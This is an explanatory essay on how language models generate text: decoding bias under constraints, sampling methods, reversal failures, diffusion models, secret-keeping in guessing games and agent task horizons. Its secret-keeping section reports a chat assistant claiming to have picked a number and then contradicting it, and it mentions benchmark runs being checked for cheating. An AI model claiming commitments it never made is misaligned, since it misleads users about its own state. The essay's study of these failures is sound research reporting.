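Suppose a model gives "an apple" a probability of 0.4, "a plum" 0.3 and "a pear" 0.3, but the text has to end in "apple" or "plum". "An apple" should then make up 0.4 / 0.7, or 57 percent, of the output. Masking allows both articles, because each can lead to a permitted text, and blocks "pear" only after the model has chosen "a". The model chooses "a" 60 percent of the time, so the output is "a plum" 60 percent of the time and "an apple" 40 percent, even though the model gives "an apple" the higher probability.

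Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, give the correct rule:

p(token | context, valid ending) ∝ p(token | context) × chance of a valid ending after that token

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the last factor is the chance that the unaltered model would finish with a valid text. This chance is 1 after "an" and 0.5 after "a", which gives the correct weights of 0.4 and 0.3. Masking in effect replaces every nonzero chance with 1.

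The distortion can be much larger. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts an example from Park and colleagues in which a model generates five digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The only permitted strings are 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. All 17 are equally likely under the model, so each should have probability 1/17. With masking, half of all outputs are 00000, because half start with 0 and the remaining digits must then also be 0.

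Park and colleagues tried this format on Mixtral, an open-weight model. When they prompted it for a binary string ending in 1, it produced one about 90 percent of the time. With masking, the same model did so only 30 percent of the time, although eight of the permitted strings end in 1.

*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) shows the same trap in English. A model had to continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. Masking allowed "mortg", which has five letters, and then blocked the rest of "mortgage".

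### Weighing several drafts

The simplest way to get the right proportions is to draw whole texts and throw away the invalid ones. On average, this takes 1/0.7, or about 1.4, draws per valid text in the fruit example, but a million if only one text in a million is valid.

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), the method Lew and colleagues used, needs fewer draws because it weighs drafts while they are incomplete. Suppose a program starts ten drafts with masking, four beginning with "an" and six with "a". At the next word, masking blocks nothing after "an", so those drafts keep a weight of 1. After "a" it blocks half of the probability, so those drafts get a weight of 0.5. The "an" drafts then have a total weight of 4 and the "a" drafts 3, so "an apple" gets 4/7 of the weight, or 57 percent. The program then copies drafts with high weights, drops those with low weights, and continues.

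Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, tested this with ten drafts on four tasks. In one task, an 8-billion-parameter model translated questions into database queries. Unaltered draws were right 53.1 percent of the time. Masking raised this to 55.9 percent, and correcting the proportions raised it to 59.7 percent. The full method, which also checked that each column belonged to the table in the query, reached 62.0 percent.

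The extra checks mattered more in data-science programming, where a 70-billion-parameter model improved from 21.3 to 40.7 percent. That task had no masking to correct, so the gain came from running unfinished programs on a test case and dropping those that crashed. Loula and colleagues call the gains from correcting masking alone modest. The checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token. But the number of drafts needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target distribution and the one that produces the drafts.

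Later work tries to produce better drafts or correct them with less computation. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of validity checks by orders of magnitude. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) guides the drafts with simpler models, for which the chance of a valid ending can be computed exactly. This method needs far fewer drafts and guarantees a valid text within any given number of tokens.

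Özgü and colleagues instead train a small program on 1,000 unconstrained outputs to estimate the chance of a valid ending, using the position in the grammar that masking software already tracks. On a set of 14 small grammars, its output distribution was four to five times closer to the target than masking's, measured by KL divergence, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long. An older method by Park and colleagues, which learns from each draw how much probability led to dead ends, was up to 20 times slower than masking, and on one full database grammar it took about 84 minutes to produce a single sample. The learned correction is not reliably better than masking, though. In a test on four database queries, masking stayed closest to the target on the only query that combined several tables.

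### Sampling for likelier answers

Power sampling has no format to enforce. It aims to make a model reason better by favouring whole answers that the model already considers likely. Karan and Du use a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method, which repeatedly rewrites a draft. The program picks a random position, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts the new version with probability:

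min(1, [p(new)^α × q(old)] / [p(old)^α × q(new)])

Here p is the model's probability for the whole draft and q is the probability of proposing that version. With α = 2, if the current draft is "a pear" and the model starts again from the first word and proposes "an apple", the ratio is (0.16 × 0.3) / (0.09 × 0.4) = 1.33, so the program always accepts the change. For the opposite change the ratio is 0.75, so the program accepts it three times in four. After enough rewrites, the draft is "an apple" 47 percent of the time, which matches the whole-text calculation.

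For real answers, Karan and Du used α = 4 and generated text in blocks of 192 tokens, attempting ten rewrites after each new block. On MATH500, this took 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary generation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
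| Unaltered draws | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Without any training, power sampling came close to reinforcement learning overall and beat it on programming. But on every benchmark, low temperature alone provided at least two thirds of the gain over sampling from the unmodified model. Low temperature can therefore improve greatly on the model's own distribution, even though applying it token by token distorts the whole-text target. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses the parallel-drafts method for the same target. It runs 7 to 40 times faster than the rewriting method and does at least as well in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

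The gains don't carry over to every problem. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested the rewriting method with a 4-billion-parameter model on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The method scored 13.75 percent on the 2025 problems, compared with 13.33 percent for greedy decoding, and 10.00 percent on the 2022 to 2024 problems, compared with 11.11 percent. It also left 22.4 percent of responses without a final answer, up from 12.2 percent with ordinary sampling.

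These methods also seem unlikely to reach their target, the power distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, ran Power-SMC with 64 drafts and found that within 64 tokens about eight of them carried nearly all the weight. They compared it with a cruder procedure that runs 16 drafts at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and copies them. With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the cruder procedure scored 70.0 percent on MATH500 and Power-SMC scored 70.6, while low-temperature sampling scored 63.1. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from picking likely drafts rather than from matching the power distribution.

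To find out how the power distribution itself would perform, Talwar and colleagues trained models to produce it. They used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, whose formula p_ref × exp(R) equals p_ref raised to the power α when the reward R is (α − 1) × ln p_ref(text). A version of Qwen2.5-7B already trained to follow instructions improved to 78.4 percent on MATH500, compared with 75.4 percent at low temperature. But the base version collapsed into answers that were much too short. The researchers conclude that the samplers avoid this problem because their output fails to converge to the power distribution.

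### The likeliest text is often a bad one

Machine translation researchers had found the same problem years earlier. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) wrote a search algorithm guaranteed to find a model's most likely translation. Adding a token always lowers a text's probability, so the search can abandon any partial translation that is already less likely than the best complete one. They compared it with greedy decoding and with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most likely partial translations at each step. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

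| Search | BLEU | Missed the likeliest translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search with ten candidates | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most likely translation was empty. The usual search methods worked only because they failed to find this empty translation. When Stahlberg and Byrne restricted the exact search to translations as long as the human one, it scored 37.9 on about half of the test sentences, slightly above beam search at 37.0. So the exact search failed mostly because it chose translations of the wrong length.

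A model's most likely text can be bad even if the model isn't badly wrong. Suppose a model gives an empty answer with probability 0.001 and spreads the rest evenly over a million good answers. Sampling from the model without altering its probabilities produces a good answer 999 times in 1,000. But each good answer has a probability of only about one in a million, so the empty answer is about 1,000 times as likely as any one of them. Even squaring the probabilities of whole texts and rescaling them to sum to 1 would raise the empty answer's probability from 0.1 percent to about 50 percent. Lew and colleagues found a real case in which a thorough search continued "The Fed says" with just "no". The model assigned this completion a probability of about 1 in 125,000, which was still higher than that of any particular long completion.

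*Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) measured how often translation models produce empty output. In 1,000 unaltered draws per sentence, an empty translation appeared at least once for between 3 and 33 percent of sentences, depending on the languages and the test set. Those sentences had an average of 1.2 empty translations among their 1,000 draws.

Part of the problem still lies in the model, since an empty translation is never right. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) attributes this to label smoothing, a training technique that deliberately lowers the model's confidence, taking about 5 percentage points off the probability of each correct token. If 40 tokens each fall from near certainty to 95 percent, the whole translation becomes about eight times less likely, while an empty translation can lose probability only on its end token.

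Larger general-purpose models have the same problem. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) searched for the likeliest responses of models from the LLaMA family. Many were empty, and others repeated the prompt. The rest were often good, especially for factual questions with a single answer. The likeliest response was more likely to be empty for open-ended requests, as one would expect if the probability is split among many good answers.

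### Faults of the drawing rule and faults of the model

In *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020), Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues attributed the lack of long-range coherence in generated text to "the greedy selection of one token at a time without lookahead". That is a fair description of greedy decoding, but sampling from a model's unaltered probabilities needs no added lookahead if those probabilities are exact, because each token's probability already accounts for every possible continuation.

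Their remedy helps to separate the two. They trained a second network to tell human text from a language model's output, then used its score to choose among the model's drafts. In theory, the best possible score for a text is the logarithm of the ratio of its human probability to its probability under the model. If the language model were exact, that score would be zero for every text, and there would be nothing to correct. But the combination had lower perplexity on unseen text than the language model alone. Perplexity doesn't depend on the sampling method, so this improvement measures an error in the model.

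Comparing altered with unaltered samples gives a more direct test. Masking caused both Mixtral's fall from 90 to 30 percent and the stranded "mortg". The model had given those dead ends little probability as finished texts, so a rule that weighed endings correctly would mostly have avoided them. By contrast, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got half of the MATH500 problems wrong in unaltered samples, so its own distribution puts that much probability on wrong solutions. Low temperature and power sampling can reduce some of these errors, but only where the right answers are also the more likely ones.

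Developers can add a step that compares finished answers, which LeCun finds missing from the generation loop, but how much it helps depends on how the answers are scored. Choosing the answer the model rates most probable can favour an empty one. On data-science problems, choosing answers by running their code nearly doubled the success rate.

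## Fixed order, no erasing and unwritten decisions

A better rule for sampling tokens doesn't change the basic loop. The model still writes from left to right and can't delete a token from its context. It also loses any decision that isn't written in the text or determined by it.

### Facts learned in one direction

All factorization orders describe the same distribution, so a network that has learned one order exactly also contains, in principle, the answers to questions asked in another. Getting them out can take a lot of computation. Suppose a model knows the mother of each of 1,000 celebrities, and someone asks it to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Bayes' rule gives:

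p(son | mother) = p(son) × p(mother | son) / p(mother)

The model could go through the celebrities one at a time, work out how likely each is to have a mother with that name, and find that only Tom Cruise fits. But learning to predict sentences that go from child to mother doesn't train a network to do that search.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues showed in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that models trained on "A is B" often fail on "B is A". They trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each fact, always with the description before the name. Given the description, the model supplied the name 96.7 percent of the time. Given the name, it supplied the description 0.1 percent of the time. When the training sentences put the name first instead, the model gave the correct name no higher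 probability after the description than a random name.

GPT-4 could name a real celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. This result is more tentative because Berglund and colleagues didn't know what GPT-4's training data contained. They also found that models can easily reverse a fact given in the context, so the problem concerns facts stored in the network's parameters.

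Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, treat this as one case of a wider problem, that a model can predict tokens very well in the order it was trained on but poorly in other orders. They trained small networks on key-value pairs, in which each key and each value was several tokens long, and tested whether the networks could produce one given the other.

| Training method | Key to value | Value to key |
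|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 100% | 0% |
| Left to right, plus copies with all tokens reversed | 100% | 0% |
| Filling in hidden tokens, always the same share | 21% | 22% |
| Filling in hidden tokens, with a share that varies from none to all | 100% | 100% |

Reversed copies don't help because they turn "Uriah Hawthorne" into "Hawthorne Uriah", which teaches the network to write names backwards. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) reverse the sentence but keep each name intact, which solves the key-value task.

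A network can also wrongly infer the reverse of a statement, such as "Bob likes Alice" from "Alice likes Bob". In a test with one-way relations by Kitouni and colleagues, training on name-preserving reversals led to such false inferences 44 percent of the time. Marking the reversed sentences as reversed reduced this to zero. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) likewise warns that swapping A and B is a fair test only if the relation has a valid inverse.

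All the networks Kitouni and colleagues tested generated their answers one token at a time, and some still answered perfectly in both directions. So the reversal failure comes from the order in which a network learns to predict tokens, not from generating them one at a time.

Ordinary next-token training still has this problem. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that it gave accuracy near zero on four reversal benchmarks, three of them with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They then trained the network on each sentence preceded by a copy with some words hidden, so the network had to work out the hidden words from the words that followed. Accuracy rose to 99.5 percent on the simplest benchmark, 45.0 percent on invented celebrities and 16.7 percent on nonsense words. It fell back to zero if they never hid the name that the reverse question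 asks for.

Even in the successful networks, the internal states for a fact and its reverse remained far apart. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the networks had probably stored the reverse as a second entry instead of storing one fact they could read both ways, though their tests would miss a complicated, nonlinear link between the two. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that training on both orders makes accuracy nearly equal in the two directions, which fits either explanation.

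Reverse questions are also harder for much larger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95 to 98 percent of the facts when given the passage leading up to each one. But without reasoning first, they couldn't reliably recall 25 to 33 percent of the facts when the questions varied in wording and direction. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones when a model had to produce the answer, but not when it could choose from four options.

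Reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly, and it helped most with obscure facts and reverse questions. This may be because a model that can write before it answers can do the search in the Tom Cruise example, by listing candidates and checking each in the direction it learned.

### Repairing a text without deleting tokens

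A correction such as "sorry, an apple" leaves the mistake in the context, where it may lead to more mistakes, as in the running-total experiments. The model can also start a new draft. If it does this in a hidden chain of thought, the reader sees only the final version, but every discarded draft still uses computation and context.

A model that works on a file can edit it. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) gave models a tool for editing their private notes, inspired by one in a coding assistant. The model writes the exact words to remove and their replacements, and a program makes the change. Although the model writes this command from left to right, the command can change any part of the notes.

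Wyatt and colleagues list among the limits of next-token prediction "the inability to revise earlier decisions in light of later ones". This limit applies to the context, but not to a document that the model can edit. A model that has an idea while writing chapter nine can use an editing tool to add the muddy boot to chapter two. It has to notice that chapter two needs the boot, and the old wording may stay in its context after it is removed from the file.

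### Filling in blanks instead of writing in order

Diffusion language models don't have to write from left to right. A common kind is trained on texts with a random share of the tokens hidden, and learns to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. Kitouni and colleagues point out that the method in the last row of the table above is a form of diffusion training.

Generation starts with a row of blanks. In each round, the network predicts a token for every blank. The program keeps some of the predictions, often the most confident ones, and leaves the other positions blank. The rounds continue until no blanks remain.

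Wyatt and colleagues describe diffusion as repeated refinement of all positions at once, but the basic blank-filling version can't revise a token after placing it. Training treats a blank as an absorbing state, so a hidden token stays hidden as the program hides more of the text. Generation runs this process backwards, so a placed token stays in place. A program can allow revision by adding a step that blanks out doubtful tokens again. Another kind of diffusion replaces tokens with random ones in training instead of hiding them, so generation can change any position in any round.

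Filling several blanks in the same round saves rounds, but it also assumes that those tokens are nearly independent given the visible ones. The network gives a separate distribution for each blank, and the program draws from each without regard to the others. In the fruit example, drawing the article and the noun at once makes 48 percent of phrases ungrammatical, the same share as when the model picks the noun without seeing the article. Filling one blank and then running the network again avoids the problem, because the second distribution then depends on the first token. But a diffusion model that fills one blank per round is using the chain rule, only in an order that can vary from text to text.

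### Diffusion and left-to-right models on the same tasks

*Beyond Autoregression* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on a path-finding task. Each graph had one correct path and one distracting branch, and the researchers varied how many nodes ahead a model had to look to choose correctly at the fork. All the models had the same three-layer design with about 6 million parameters, and each trained on 50,000 examples.

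The left-to-right network solved the task only when it had to look at most one node ahead, and otherwise did little better than guessing. The diffusion network solved it perfectly at every distance up to five. Writing the path backwards didn't help the left-to-right network, because Ye and colleagues had made the task symmetric, so reversal only swapped the easy cases with the hard ones.

More data helped the left-to-right network, but the amount needed grew exponentially with distance in nodes. With the data held at 50,000 examples, even a network enlarged to 1.5 billion parameters didn't learn every distance. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, pretrained on ordinary text, learned them all after further training on the task. Since LLaMA also generates text from left to right, the small networks' failure must come from learning rather than from the left-to-right form of the output.

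Ye and colleagues' explanation resembles Frydenlund's argument about easier cases. A diffusion network is trained on the same fork many times with different parts of the path visible, and some of these views make the choice easy. When the researchers hid everything after the fork, giving the diffusion network the same task as the left-to-right one, it still predicted the right node better.

They also trained models on harder puzzles, giving extra weight to tokens that were hard for the network to predict. In the simplest version of their formula, a token's weight is 1 minus the probability the network gives it, so a token predicted with probability 0.99 has a weight of 0.01 and one predicted with probability 0.1 has a weight of 0.9. On the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, the diffusion model solved 91.5 percent of problems, while its left-to-right counterpart solved 45.8 percent. On Sudoku, the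 scores were 100 and 20.7 percent, respectively.

The advantage was smaller and less consistent on natural text. Kitouni and colleagues trained 100-million-parameter networks from scratch on Wikipedia passages and tested them on facts in both directions. They also further trained Mistral 7B, a left-to-right model about 70 times larger, on the same passages.

| Model | Questions in the order of the text | Reverse questions |
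|---|---|---|
| Left to right, 100 million parameters | 14% | 4.3% |
| Diffusion-style training, 100 million parameters | 11% | 7.9% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 21% | 5.2% |

Diffusion-style training did best on reverse questions, beating even the much larger model, but did worse than ordinary training on questions in the usual order. Kitouni and colleagues suggest it did worse because predicting any part of a text from any other part is much harder to learn than predicting the next token. A small network has to divide its capacity among many more kinds of question, most of which a user may never ask.

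Developers have since built general-purpose diffusion models, including LLaDA and Google's Gemini Diffusion, according to Wyatt and colleagues. The puzzle results are poor evidence of how such models compare with left-to-right models of similar size and training compute. The networks in the puzzle experiments were trained on a single kind of problem, in which the main difficulty is looking ahead and the length of the answer hardly varies.

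### Secrets that the model never chose

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argued that a chatbot asked to think of an object doesn't settle on one. It makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones, and at the end it names an object that fits them all. They gave no measurements, but they proposed that a user could check this by regenerating the final reply, since the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well.

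This is because the network's internal states depend only on its parameters and the tokens so far. Chance enters only when the program draws a token. Suppose a user asks a model to choose one of ten options secretly and to reply only "DONE". After that reply, the text and the network's state are the same in every run. The network might favour one option in every run, but it can't have picked the third in one run and the eighth in another. This is consistent with Claude preparing "rabbit" before writing its line of verse, because the text up to the line break determined that preparation.

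Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran this test on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters and Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion. When asked later which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten. They could keep a secret once the context contained one. Given a sentence such as "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", they put about 99.9 percent of the probability on that choice. In a separate test, both recovered the chosen item in all 160 cases.

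### How redrawing can pass for a secret

In a guessing game, a host can give consistent answers without keeping a secret in mind. Suppose the secret is a number from 1 to 4. One host picks a number at random before the first question. A second host picks a new number at random for each question, from those that fit all earlier answers, then answers truthfully about that number and forgets it. If the first question is "Is it even?", both hosts say yes half the time. If the answer was yes, only 2 and 4 remain, so both say yes to "Is it above 2?" half the time. By the chain rule, any given series of answers has the same probability with either host, and Kuhn's theorem extends this result to any way the other player chooses questions.

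In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) simulated both hosts in the game Bulls and Cows. The host has a five-digit number with no repeated digits and, after each guess, reports how many digits are in the right place and how many are correct but misplaced. There are 27,216 possible numbers. Players needed 5.92 guesses on average against either host.

But the redrawing host has a much harder job, because it has to find a number that fits every earlier answer, while an honest host only compares each guess with one number. In the simulation, a host that took account of the history on 95 percent of turns, and otherwise ignored it, contradicted itself in 12 percent of games. A host that always ignored the history contradicted itself in 79 percent of games by the fifth turn. Once no number fits all the answers, no later answer can remove the contradiction.

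On November 26, 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against ChatGPT's voice mode. In every game the assistant said it had picked a number, then contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility, but when the player guessed 73685, the assistant replied that two digits were in the right place. When asked for its number at the end, in four games it named one that conflicted with most of its answers, and in the other it said it had forgotten. Five games on one account give only a rough idea of the failure rate, but the transcripts are public, so anyone can check the contradictions.

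Contradictions can have causes other than a missing choice. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions comparing a secret object with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. The model contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average and answered all 250 without a contradiction in 13.5 percent of trials. They attribute this mainly to the lack of a lasting internal choice. But when they told the model the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, it still succeeded in only 27.5 percent of trials. Much of the failure must therefore have another cause, such as mistakes in the comparisons themselves.

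### Rewinding the conversation

Redrawing also fails if someone can return to the same point and ask a different question. If an honest host has picked a number from 1 to 10, and ten copies of the conversation each ask about a different number, the host would say yes in exactly one copy. The probabilities of a yes should therefore add up to one. Huang and colleagues tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025, and for 11 of them the total was below 0.05. These models said no to nearly every number, perhaps because any single guess is unlikely to be right.

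A total of one doesn't prove there is a secret, since a host that says yes to each of ten numbers with probability 0.1 also reaches it. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085 with ten numbers, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty.

Baldelli and colleagues used a stricter test in Hangman, with the model as the host who chooses a word and the player guessing its letters. After four turns, they copied the conversation. In one copy they asked the model for its word. In each of five others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the letters so far, and one of the five candidates was the word the model had named. A model passed if it said yes to that word and no to the rest. A host that picked a new word at random from only those five in each copy would pass about 8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.8⁴). Four open-weight models passed in 2 to 12 percent of games when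 they could see only the public conversation, and in 82 to 98 percent when their hidden reasoning from earlier turns stayed in the context.

Short private notes, usually under 100 tokens, worked about as well for most of the models and used roughly a tenth of the space. In a second task, the models played a patient with an undisclosed illness so that a medical student could practise diagnosis. The models needed a place to store the secret, but having one wasn't always enough. Notes helped three of them in this task, while one with 32 billion parameters stayed at 20 percent or below with every kind of note.

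Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a host which sees only the public conversation can't guarantee answers that match one fixed secret while the conversation leaves that secret undetermined. If two words still fit and a question would distinguish them, the host's answer has the same distribution whichever word was meant to be the secret. The redrawing host doesn't contradict this theorem, because although its answers always fit some word, which word they fit depends on later questions.

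Whether a deployed model can keep a choice secret therefore depends on what the system around it retains. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, many interfaces have discarded hidden reasoning after each turn, while newer Claude models keep it by default and OpenAI lets developers keep it. The intermediate results stored to speed up generation can't hold a secret choice, because they are determined entirely by the tokens.

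A host that hasn't committed to a number can also cheat without contradicting itself. In the Bulls and Cows simulation, a host that always gave the answer that left the most possible numbers raised the average game length from 5.92 to 8.37 guesses. Kocakir and Ugurdag propose that a server outside the model draw the number, score the guesses and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the number before the first guess. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the number, but the player can check at the end that the number matches it.

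## Long projects and goal pursuit by deployed models

Deployed AI agents directly test the claim that a system writing one token at a time can't carry out long projects, provided that the agents write this way. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch page for the company's newest models, advertises a mode that speeds up "token generation" and gives prices per output token. That wording fits autoregressive generation, but it would also fit a diffusion model that fills in blanks in any order, whose results would not count against the claim. Anthropic's rhyming experiments treated an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as one that writes token by token, and this is still the usual design for large language models.

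### How an agent keeps a project going

An agent is a language model plus a program, called a scaffold or harness, that gives the model tools. The model writes tokens that form a command, such as one to open a file. The program runs the command and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there.

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a payroll program to a new database. The model might start by writing a file that lists twelve steps. It works on step one, runs the tests, reads the error messages and fixes what failed before marking the step done. By step five, the context window may be nearly full. The software running the agent can then start a new context with only the user's request, the list of steps and the model's notes, which might include the fact that the holiday-pay table uses an old date format.

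The list counts as a plan under the definition drawn from Bratman's work, even if nothing inside the network represents step twelve while the model works on step one. The notes serve the same purpose as the word "left" on the forgetful player's hand. If the model doesn't write down the date format, the new context won't include it.

Agents can also try again after a failure. If one attempt at a step succeeds 30 percent of the time, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds 97 percent of the time. The agent benefits only if a test can identify the successful attempt and the attempts don't all fail for the same reason.

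### How a result at the end changes each token

Developers train agents for such work with reinforcement learning on whole tasks. The model makes several attempts at a task, and an automatic test gives each finished attempt a reward R. The reward formula describes the best possible model, but not how training moves towards it. In a simple version of the method, each update adjusts the network's parameters to increase this sum over all the attempts:

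(R − average R) × [ln p(token 1 | context) + ln p(token 2 | context) + …]

The bracket is the logarithm of the probability of everything the model wrote in that attempt, which the chain rule splits into one term per token. The update therefore raises the probability of every token in an above-average attempt and lowers it for every token in a below-average one. Tool results are also in the context, but they add no terms because the model didn't generate them.

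Suppose a model tries to fix a bug eight times and succeeds twice. The average reward is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. Four attempts, including both successes, began by reproducing the bug, and these total 2 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = +1. The other four began by editing the code and all failed, for a total of −1. Training on these attempts makes the model more likely to begin by reproducing the bug, although that step itself earned no reward.

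A pointless detour in a successful attempt also gets +0.75, and showing that the detour didn't help takes many more attempts. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. The method also needs a test that can score the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing a report by MIT Technology Review, notes that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm.

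### Task length as a measure

METR's main measure is the 50 percent time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts that a model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR measures the length of most tasks by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do them, then averaging the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI model six times on every task, using a scaffold chosen for that model, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

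A horizon of ten hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. But METR's long tasks still require coherence. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem and the agent has to keep track of what it has already tried.

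| Model | METR published its estimate in | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The last two figures come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March that forecast seemed much too conservative.

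*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published on November 20. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

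An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may still succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others. METR found this pattern in GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every task, six runs of the same task would all succeed only 1.6 percent of the time, and all fail equally rarely. Much of the failure therefore came from tasks that GPT-5 couldn't do at all, so random slips that build up over a long text can't be the main explanation.

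The exact horizons are uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they take people. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks at the time couldn't give reliable estimates above 16 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

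The same proportional increase in the length of tasks AI can complete is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

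Reliability also falls well before the headline figure. In the curve that METR (2026) fits to each model, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50 percent horizon and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and β is 1, the model completes 80 percent of ten-hour tasks. It would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. However, METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because they depend too much on the method and on a few broken tasks.

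### Longer work outside the benchmark

Unlike METR's tasks, ordinary work is often not self-contained, and an automatic test often can't score it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete the research tasks that its staff give them. In October 2026, without help, the agents completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the agents might do worse on the rest.

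Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). The same models wrote one token at a time in both kinds of work, so a general limit on token-by-token output can't explain a gap that large.

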